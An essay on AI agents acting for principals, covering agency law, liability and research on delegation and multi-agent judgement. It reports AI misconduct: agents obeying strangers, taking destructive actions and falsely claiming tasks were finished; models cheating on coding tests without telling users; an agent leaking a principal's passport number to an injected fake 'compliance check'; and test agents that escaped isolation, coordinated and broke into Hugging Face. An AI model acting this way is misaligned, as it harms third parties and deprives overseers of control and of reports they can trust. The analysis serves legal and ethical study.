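Components built from language models can also talk to each other before they decide, and this can change their judgements. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds, and the models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good.

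Ratings were higher in groups. The overall effect was 0.31 in log-odds, which means that discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, the effect was 0.594, or about 1.8 times the odds. Impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley with a switch, showed no significant change. The effect also varied between models:

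| Model | Effect of the group (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Human groups shift in the same direction, and one recent study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The cause seems to be different in the models. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to accept direct harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues' estimates for impartial concern fell significantly in three models and rose significantly in none, so their suggestion that some groups became more impartial is doubtful.

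A utilitarian might welcome the shift, so it is not necessarily an error. But it means a developer who tests one copy of a model cannot assume that several copies together will reach the same verdict.

The order in which models answer matters too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of disputes, while the other two did so in 28 to 41 per cent.

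When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist. Each model that had already given a verdict in the same round raised the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing that verdict about ninefold, of Gemini choosing it about fivefold, and of Claude choosing it hardly at all. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude answered first, but only about 40 per cent of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, so individual verdicts may not be stable, but differences this large across 1,000 disputes are unlikely to be chance.

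These models are now old, but newer ones also respond to group pressure. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first gave its own judgement, then read arguments from three copies of itself assigned to support or oppose that judgement. The more capable models generally kept their judgement when two of the three copies opposed it but changed it when all three did. One model even became more confident when only one copy supported it.

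A unanimous verdict after discussion may therefore show only that the last dissenter gave way. A designer can guard against this by having every component record a verdict before it receives the others'. In the simultaneous debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the models' first verdicts differed in 46 per cent of disputes, but by the end they disagreed in only 17 per cent.

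## Agents that act for someone else

Checkers and voting rules affect how Ana's assistant decides, but the assistant decides on her behalf. Most writing on machine morality has described a moral agent as someone who pursues their own desires and accepts morality as a limit on how they do it. Johnson and Powers's *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009) starts instead with people whose job is to pursue someone else's interests.

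### Brokers and programs

Lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers are surrogate agents. They do what a client authorises them to do, for the client's benefit. Their personal stake in the work is in filling the role well. Clients judge them by their diligence and by whether they stayed within their authority. Role morality is the set of standards that comes with such a position.

Johnson and Powers argue that computers resemble surrogates closely enough for people to discuss their moral agency without first settling whether they are conscious. Some features of the role carry over better than others:

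| | Human surrogate | Computer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interests it serves | The client's | The user's |
| Limits on what it does | The client's authorisation and the rules of the role | The user's instructions and the program |
| Own interest in the role | A fee, a reputation, pride in the work | No obvious equivalent |
| Gathering information | Often the surrogate's own duty | Depends on the program and the user |
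| Poor work | The client can sue the surrogate | The client cannot sue the program |

A broker who neglects clients loses business and may end up in court. Neither threat affects a program, which is a good reason to set standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, as Johnson and Powers suggest, perhaps before anyone deploys the agents.

The difference in information has narrowed since they wrote. Ana's assistant can search her e-mails, and it found a garage report that she had not opened. A diligent human broker who found the report would have rung her before advertising the car. The assistant did not, so, judged as a surrogate, it failed Ana first and then the buyer.

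### Three meanings of "agent"

Calling a program a broker is still partly a metaphor. Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, distinguish three things people mean when they call an artefact an agent:

- **Causal efficacy.** The artefact makes a difference to what happens, always in combination with people. A refrigerator keeps food cold only if its owner pays the electricity bill and the power company's staff go to work.
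- **Acting for.** The artefact performs a task that someone has delegated to it. A traffic light directs cars on behalf of the regulators and engineers who put it there.
- **Autonomy.** In the engineering sense, the artefact operates without immediate human control. In the moral sense, an agent chooses freely and acts for reasons, which Johnson and Noorman think only humans do.

A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic do the same job, but only the officer can answer for doing it badly. People who delegate a task to another person usually hand over responsibility for it too, but when they delegate to an artefact, they hand over only the task. On this view, human beings remain responsible for Ana's sale.

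Johnson calls the combined roles of designer, system and user the "triad of intentionality". The system's part is only that people have set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

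Johnson gives the same analysis of a program that breaks into computers and learns better techniques. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but they took a risk by creating and launching it and can answer for that risk. In the car sale, the triad points to the developers, who let the assistant advertise cars without a way to report faults, and to Ana, who delegated the sale without checking the car's condition.

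In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), the philosopher Philip Brey objects to treating artefacts as having intentional states. He points out that a car slows down at a speed bump because designers and traffic controllers intended it to, not because the speed bump did. This objection does little to weaken Johnson's triad, since she also denies that computers have mental states and traces the system's intentionality back to people.

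In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon accepts the first two meanings of "agent" but criticises both versions of the third. Engineers prepare a system, run it, find an error and take it back for repair, so its abilities come from a joint effort between people and machine. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" does not describe how anyone designs these systems. That seems right about development, but the word still describes something important about use, because Ana's assistant can agree a sale while she is asleep, however many people helped to build it.

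Tollon's stronger criticism is that the moral sense of autonomy relies on Johnson's contested idea of free will. He also describes a military drone that flies by itself to a location that a human chose after mistaking civilians for terrorists. The drone operates autonomously, but the human is to blame. Independence from immediate control is therefore not enough for moral responsibility. Johnson and Noorman would agree, since they warn against confusing the two senses of autonomy.

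### Whether a role excuses the agent

A defence lawyer may keep a client's confession secret, even if it would be wrong for a neighbour to do so. The usual justification has three steps:

1. Some institutions, such as courts, work better when each side has someone who puts that side first.
2. Nobody can do this while giving equal weight to the other side's interests.
3. A person in such a role may therefore do some things for a client that would otherwise be wrong, as long as they follow the role's rules.

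Suppose the law where Ana lives allows a broker to stay silent about a fault unless the buyer asks. If the assistant is her broker, it seems allowed to stay silent too.

One problem is that the justification relies on the institution to protect the other side. In a criminal court, the prosecution has its own lawyers and a judge enforces the rules. The buyer of Ana's car had an agent, but it only compared prices and had no information about the gearbox. The justification would be more convincing in a market where buyers routinely bring a mechanic. Legal permission to stay silent does not make up for the missing protection, since a legislature might allow silence only because it is hard to prove what a seller knew.

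The role also gives a broker more reason to keep Ana's lowest acceptable price secret than to keep quiet about the gearbox. Revealing the price would destroy her bargaining position, and the buyer can know what he is buying without it, but not without knowing about the gearbox.

Ana also never asked the assistant to keep the fault quiet. A human broker who withheld the report from the client as well could not claim to have been following the client's wishes. The assistant should at least have told Ana about the fault and asked her what to do.

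If she had then insisted on silence, a human broker could have cited the role to avoid blame. This excuse is irrelevant to the assistant if, as Johnson and Noorman hold, it bears no responsibility. Developers must still decide how to design an assistant that many sellers will use. One silent broker costs one buyer 2,000 euros, but an assistant that stayed silent in 100,000 sales would cost buyers 200 million. That is a good reason to hold it to a stricter rule than the law sets for a single broker, and to have it refuse to hide serious faults that a buyer is unlikely to discover.

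### What a principal can authorise

A principal cannot give an agent permissions she lacks. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, trace this idea to Hobbes and Locke: a delegate exercises an entitlement the principal already holds and does not acquire a new one. If it would be wrong for Ana to hide the fault, it would also be wrong for an agent selling on her behalf to hide it.

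Pattison and colleagues mainly use the principle to argue for more access. They think people entitled to use a website should ordinarily be able to do so through an authorised agent. One objection is that the user's permission may not be enough. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a standard requiring authorisation from both the user and the platform. Another objection is that an agent can make thousands of requests in the time a person makes one, so the same entitlement may have very different effects when an agent uses it. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, but only by the least restrictive means available.

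The assistant may also have instructions from people other than Ana. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes published rules under which a model obeys first the company that deploys it, then the developer, and then the user. The deploying company can put instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives with each request and the user may never see. The company might tell the assistant to favour a pricing service that pays the company a commission. Agency law forbids human agents from taking secret benefits of this kind.

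Hidden instructions can also protect other people, and a user has no right to an assistant's help with fraud. But when a developer's idea of harmlessness overrides the user's wishes, the user cannot easily tell whether the override protects other people or the developer's profits. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify problems with AI agents and ask how computer science can solve them.

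### Agents that refuse illegal instructions

The law could provide a more public limit on loyalty. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They would apply this especially in high-stakes settings such as government, and to a broad set of laws that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and worry that a government staffed by them would carry out orders that human officials might refuse.

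Earlier proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes, look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would impose legal duties directly on the agents, in addition to holding people liable for what their agents do. Liability is a weak safeguard in government work, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

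*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, quotes the reasoning behind it. Agency law developed on the assumption that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals tell them. Without that duty, a principal could profit from an agent's crimes while others suffered the harm. Anyone who could afford an AI agent with no such duty would have the same opportunity.

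Critics have raised several objections:

- **Loopholes.** *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find hacks beyond human comprehension. An agent that treated the law as a duty might respect its purpose, but nobody has a reliable way to build one or to distinguish it from an agent that merely complies.
- **Poor fit.** *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.
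- **Redundancy.** In a discussion of an earlier version of the idea, *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic argued that an AI which followed human preferences would already obey any law that was obviously good.

The redundancy objection is the weakest, because the proposal matters most when the principal's preferences conflict with everyone else's. The other two objections show that obeying the law is not enough, but an agent that refuses clearly illegal orders is still much safer than one that accepts them. The car sale shows a clearer limit, because a law-following assistant could publish the same advertisement if the law allows sellers to keep quiet about faults.

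### Testing agents that negotiate

General-purpose surrogates are already available to the public. Pattison and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can control a browser where the user is already logged in, so it can reach much of what the user can, including paywalled articles. In July 2026, they expected agents to soon search, negotiate and buy things for people across much of their online lives.

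In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how well language models serve a principal when they negotiate. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench combines 252 situations, such as refund disputes and private sales, with seven tactics for the other side, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The agent receives a threshold for offers it may accept by itself and a limit it must never go beyond, and it must ask the principal about anything in between. The principal and the other side are programs with fixed rules, so every model faces the same conditions.

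Liu took five duties from American agency law and ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios:

| Duty | What the test measured | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms beyond the principal's limit | 1–26% of episodes |
| Authority | Making a deal or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% of episodes |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit (the test also covered other private facts) | 2–80% of episodes |
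| Candour | Asking the principal to approve an amount nobody had offered | 0–27% of episodes |
| Diligence | Taking the matter higher when an institution refused to move | 7–75% of such episodes |

Only the first three duties count towards the main score, "faithful success", which requires the agent to reach the right outcome without breaching any of them. In a tenth of the scenarios, the right outcome is to walk away. The models scored between 6 and 75 per cent, while a careful rule-based program scored 92 per cent.

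Reaching a deal was weak evidence that the agent had behaved properly, since 48 per cent of all agreements involved at least one breach. Even for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 18 per cent of agreements did.

Liu also measured what a disclosure costs. If *r* is the principal's limit, *v* the value of the deal and *v*\* the best value a faithful agent could get, the normalised surplus is

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*).

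If Ana's limit were 7,000 euros and the best possible price 9,000, a sale at 8,000 would give a surplus of 0.5. The careful program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, its surplus fell to zero, because the other side then offered that amount and refused to go higher. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit such information, so revealing the limit may reduce the surplus less in practice.

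The most effective tactic, hiding an instruction in a message to the agent, reduced faithful success by 12 percentage points on average. One model responded to a fake "compliance check" by sending its principal's passport number and home address.

The remedies Liu tried on one model did not raise its score significantly. A written checklist of duties made little difference. A software guard on binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but private information still leaked because the guard did not read messages.

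These scores probably understate what the best commercial agents can do. Liu tested only open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning where possible. The ranking of duties may also differ in stronger models.

A more basic limitation is that the main score measures only whether the agent meets its duties to its principal. Liu defines candour as making no false claims, which permits silence. Liu also did not score what the agents told the other side. If Ana had authorised a sale at 9,000 euros, her assistant could have achieved faithful success while the buyer lost 2,000.

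### Agents unsure whom they serve

All five duties assume that the agent can identify its principal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it is less clear who the principal is. They gave AI agents e-mail accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and connected them to a chat server. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also message it. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

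Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions on their machines. Some were vulnerable to people impersonating an owner. Agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one case, an agent trying to protect a secret disabled its own e-mail program without properly checking that the information was gone.

Other attacks failed, including attempts to manipulate agents socially and to get their help forging e-mails. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. They used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and software that often malfunctioned. Still, the agents could not reliably recognise when to stop and ask the principal, an ability that any human surrogate needs.

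Suppose the buyer's agent had e-mailed Ana's assistant in Ana's name, agreeing to sell for 6,000 euros. If the assistant had accepted the message as genuine, it would have sold the car for far too little while appearing to follow her orders. Credentials that prove who authorised what could prevent this, but they would not have revealed the gearbox fault to Ana or the buyer.

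## What people answer for when an agent acts for them

Credentials can prove that Ana gave her assistant an instruction, but not what she meant the instruction to allow. An instruction like "Get me a good price" lets the assistant decide how to get it, and some principals would rather not know what it did.

### Delegation and cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how much cheating people request when a machine will do it for them. In the first study, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and ten sixes paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

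- **Rules.** The participant specified which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** The participant trained the program on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
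|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on the participant's choice of examples | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | about 15% |

A second study, which let participants choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages. The lowest figure may be misleading, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial a single notch away from accuracy as partly cheating. But the main findings held when they compared the reported rolls instead.

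Köbis and colleagues think the difference comes from what participants have to spell out. A participant who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has written down a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money and can tell themselves that the program lied.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. By the participants' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from AI agents than from human ones. Some participants only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do the right thing, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

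The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to comply. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. General reminders about fairness did little to stop three of the four models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's message, worked best, but each task would need its own.

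People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing an agent that behaves dishonestly. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest ones. A seller who picks whichever assistant gets the highest prices might be doing the same without realising it.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave newer models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the problem in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. When these three cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27 per cent of the time. No one told the models to cheat, so the experiment does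 not show how they would respond to a dishonest order. It does show that different models can act very differently on the same instruction, and that the principal may never find out that a model cheated.

### Vague instructions and blame

A vague instruction also protects the principal from other people's blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Each participant read one of three versions and rated blame from 0 to 100:

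| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the means) | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Leaving out the means reduced the user's blame by 37 points, and leaving out the goal as well made almost no further difference. A principal could therefore ask for the proceeds of a crime and still reduce their blame by not specifying how to get them.

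These ratings describe how people assign blame, not how much blame the user deserves. The user in the story had an innocent goal, and there are many honest ways to make money. But the participants who turned the dial towards profit had seen the rolls, and the only way to earn more than the rolls were worth was to misreport them. Their instruction was vague only in its wording, so they seem nearly as blameworthy as someone who wrote the rule out.

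Blame should therefore depend more on what the principal knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, than on how detailed the instruction was. Asking for a good price was not a request to deceive anyone. But if Ana suspected the gearbox was faulty and left the garage's e-mail unopened so that she could truthfully say she hadn't known, she would be much more to blame, even though her instruction was the same.

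### How far a principal's responsibility extends

One moral position is that people are responsible for everything their agents do. It follows fairly naturally from Johnson and Noorman's view that someone who delegates to an artefact hands over only the task. The principal also chose to run the risk and collects the profit. Ignorance is no excuse under this position, so nobody gains by staying ignorant.

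This view is too harsh as an account of blame. If a criminal secretly tampered with Ana's assistant and it then emptied a stranger's bank account, she would be no more blameworthy than a driver whose brakes someone had cut. The view is more plausible as a rule about who should pay.

A narrower position limits responsibility to what the principal could foresee. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which is about AI systems that attack computer networks to find their weaknesses, suggests that users who delegate authority to a system remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. It assumes that the model and the tools contain no hidden malicious instructions. Limiting responsibility to foreseeable actions fits the usual condition that people are responsible only if they could have known the likely consequences.

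*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent might commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because neither its developers nor the user who prompted it can predict what it will do.

The disagreement is about how precisely someone has to foresee a harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about. They conclude that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

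That seems right, but a lot depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Ana can do something about a risk as specific as the assistant leaving a known fault out of the advertisement. But "the assistant may do something harmful" is true of every agent, so a principal who had to answer for any harm of that kind would again be responsible for everything.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement is meant to cover harms that nobody could have foreseen. It draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander and saw no reason to do anything for the family. Goetze argues that computing professionals are similarly tied to the systems they build, so they should take responsibility for the harm those systems do by explaining it and helping to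 put it right, even when they do not deserve blame.

This explains why "it wasn't our fault" can be true and still be an inadequate response. But Goetze's idea is less helpful for working out how much of the 2,000 euros Ana's buyer should expect, or from which of the many people who built the assistant. A company could also offer a sincere apology where it ought to offer money. Who has to pay is mostly a legal question.

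### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law determines when an agent's deal binds the principal. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act in this way. It has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the agent is authorised.

Suppose Ana tells her assistant not to sell for less than 8,000 euros, and tells the buyer that the assistant is handling the sale for her. If the assistant accepts 7,500, it has acted without actual authority. But if the assistant were human, apparent authority would still bind Ana to the sale, because she told the buyer that the assistant was acting for her and the buyer did not know about the limit.

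Apparent authority is easier to apply to a machine than actual authority, because it depends on what the buyer believed. Actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and it is unclear whether software has beliefs. A court could avoid the problem by asking how a reasonable person would have understood Ana's instructions.

Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority to act.

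The law also gives principals remedies against bad agents. A human broker who sold for 7,500 against orders would owe Ana compensation. One who took a secret commission from the buyer would have to hand it over and could also lose the fee. If an agent had no authority of any kind, the principal isn't bound, but the other party can usually sue the agent for claiming to have authority.

All these remedies require an agent that has money and legal duties. Ana's assistant owns nothing and, because it is not a legal person, has no legal duties. She can sue only the companies that built and supplied it.

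### Attempts to blame the machine

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for anything else on its website. The claim was small and the decision does not bind other courts, but it is hard to see how the argument could have succeeded, since the passenger could not have collected compensation from a chatbot.

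Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, connects that decision with a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google had argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier says the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with software just to avoid liability for mistakes.

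California put a similar principle into law with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes this too broadly, as a bar on arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. The law does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to other people's fault.

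The company that supplies an agent may be liable as well as the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday, whose AI software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

At a Reuters event in September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, described AI agents as tools. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he resisted describing them as actors that "break loose". He said that where companies had reported systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems were following instructions someone had given them. His conference remarks have no legal force.

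### Compensation and contracts

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to get compensation for some harms. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. As Hennis explains, it treats software as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

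The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Ana's buyer paid too much for a car, which is a purely financial loss, so he would have to rely on other law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Victims with fault-based claims still depend on national rules and have to prove what happened inside systems they cannot inspect.

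Businesses can also shift losses by contract. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) describes new terms at Citi, PNC and Citizens that make customers responsible for what other companies' AI agents do with their accounts. JPMorgan and Bank of America made similar announcements earlier. At Citi, customers are responsible even if hackers take over the agent. Citi's own agents are exempt, so a customer's risk for the same task can depend on whose agent does it.

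The banks have a reasonable point, since a customer who gives an outside program her password creates a risk that the bank did not choose. Like the principle that Air Canada lost under, the rule also makes whoever deploys an agent answer for it. But an airline can test and correct its chatbot, whereas a customer can do very little about a security flaw in someone else's product. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested easily obeyed people who were not their owners. If a customer's agent obeyed a stranger in this way and emptied her account, she would bear the whole loss under terms like Citi's. Whether courts will enforce such terms is unsettled.

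### Where the machine's share of blame goes

Jurors still blame a machine when it is excluded as a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. They were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and asked to divide the fault again without it.

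In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. The figure depends on how one measures the movement. Blame that moves to the victim can reduce her compensation. Suppose she loses 100,000 dollars, and 20 percentage points of fault move from the AI to her. In states that reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, she receives 20,000 dollars less. In the few that bar compensation for any victim who is even slightly at fault, she could receive nothing.

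Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the full amount due to her from any one of the careless parties. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money. It would not restore the damages she loses when jurors shift blame to her, because the court deducts her share first.

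### Agents that exceeded their instructions

All these rules are easiest to apply when an agent does roughly what someone asked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could attack software, and that it had left out some of the usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

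According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

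The agents had no actual authority for this. One of them wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. It paused, and another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead. The agents also had no apparent authority, because OpenAI had never told Hugging Face that they acted on its behalf.

The agents' lack of authority would release OpenAI from a contract they made, but not necessarily from paying for damage they caused. Employers often have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even when the employees use methods the employer has forbidden, and these agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. A court could extend that rule to software, or it could ignore the agents' status and ask whether OpenAI had been careless.

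Ferguson's description does not fit this case well, because OpenAI set the goal but nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. If liability depended only on who gave the instruction, Hugging Face would have nobody to hold liable. Hennis concludes that liability depends on who has control, and OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the network the models escaped from.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but decided to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks for court orders, the surrender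 of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law.

If foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, it is a weak defence for OpenAI to say that nobody predicted this particular series of break-ins. OpenAI isolated the agents because models with these skills might attack something outside the test, so it had foreseen that kind of harm. It also had warnings. By its own account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. As with Ana's garage report, the knowledge had not reached the people making the decision.

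AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending a claim for damages by arguing that the models had acted autonomously, though the company could still argue about foreseeability. Moral entanglement would require other things of OpenAI, some of which it has done. It published a technical report, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and tightened its safeguards. The attorney general disputes how open the company has been. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

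Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This might help OpenAI show that it was as careful as its competitors. But if every laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI would have more difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen it.

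## Harm and agency spread across many agents

OpenAI controlled all the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so California had an obvious company to sue. In the car sale, Ana's assistant, the pricing service and the buyer's agent worked for different people, and each did something that looks harmless. One approach to the buyer's loss is to hold the contributors responsible for what their acts jointly caused. Another is to treat some or all of them as a single agent that caused it.

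### Harmless acts that add up

*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) explains distributed moral action by comparing it with distributed knowledge. Suppose one person knows that a car is either in the garage or with Jill, and another knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has it, but between them they have enough information to work it out. Similarly, acts that are morally neutral or negligible by themselves can together have good or bad effects.

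Floridi's main examples are of morally good outcomes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain gave a charity £15 whenever someone opened an account for one of its charity credit cards, another £2.50 if the customer used the card within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. A customer who spent £1,000 would bring in £20. Between 1994 and 2007 the Oxfam cards raised £3 million, as much as 150,000 such customers would bring in.

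Harm can build up in the same way, for example when many herders each graze a few animals on a shared pasture until nothing grows. Floridi suggests that an environment can absorb small effects up to a threshold. In the simplest case, if each of *n* acts adds harm *h* and the environment can absorb *T*, the damage begins when *nh* exceeds *T*, even if *h* is tiny.

In the car sale, by contrast, the loss came from a combination of different acts rather than from many similar ones. The price was harmful only because the advertisement left out the gearbox, much as the fact about the garage reveals where the car is only when combined with the fact about Jill.

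### Why intentions miss such harms

People often assume that if two acts are neutral, their combination is neutral too. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, traces this assumption to an ethics that considers only what people intend. Suppose Alice intends *a*, Bob intends *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that Alice and Bob intend *C*:

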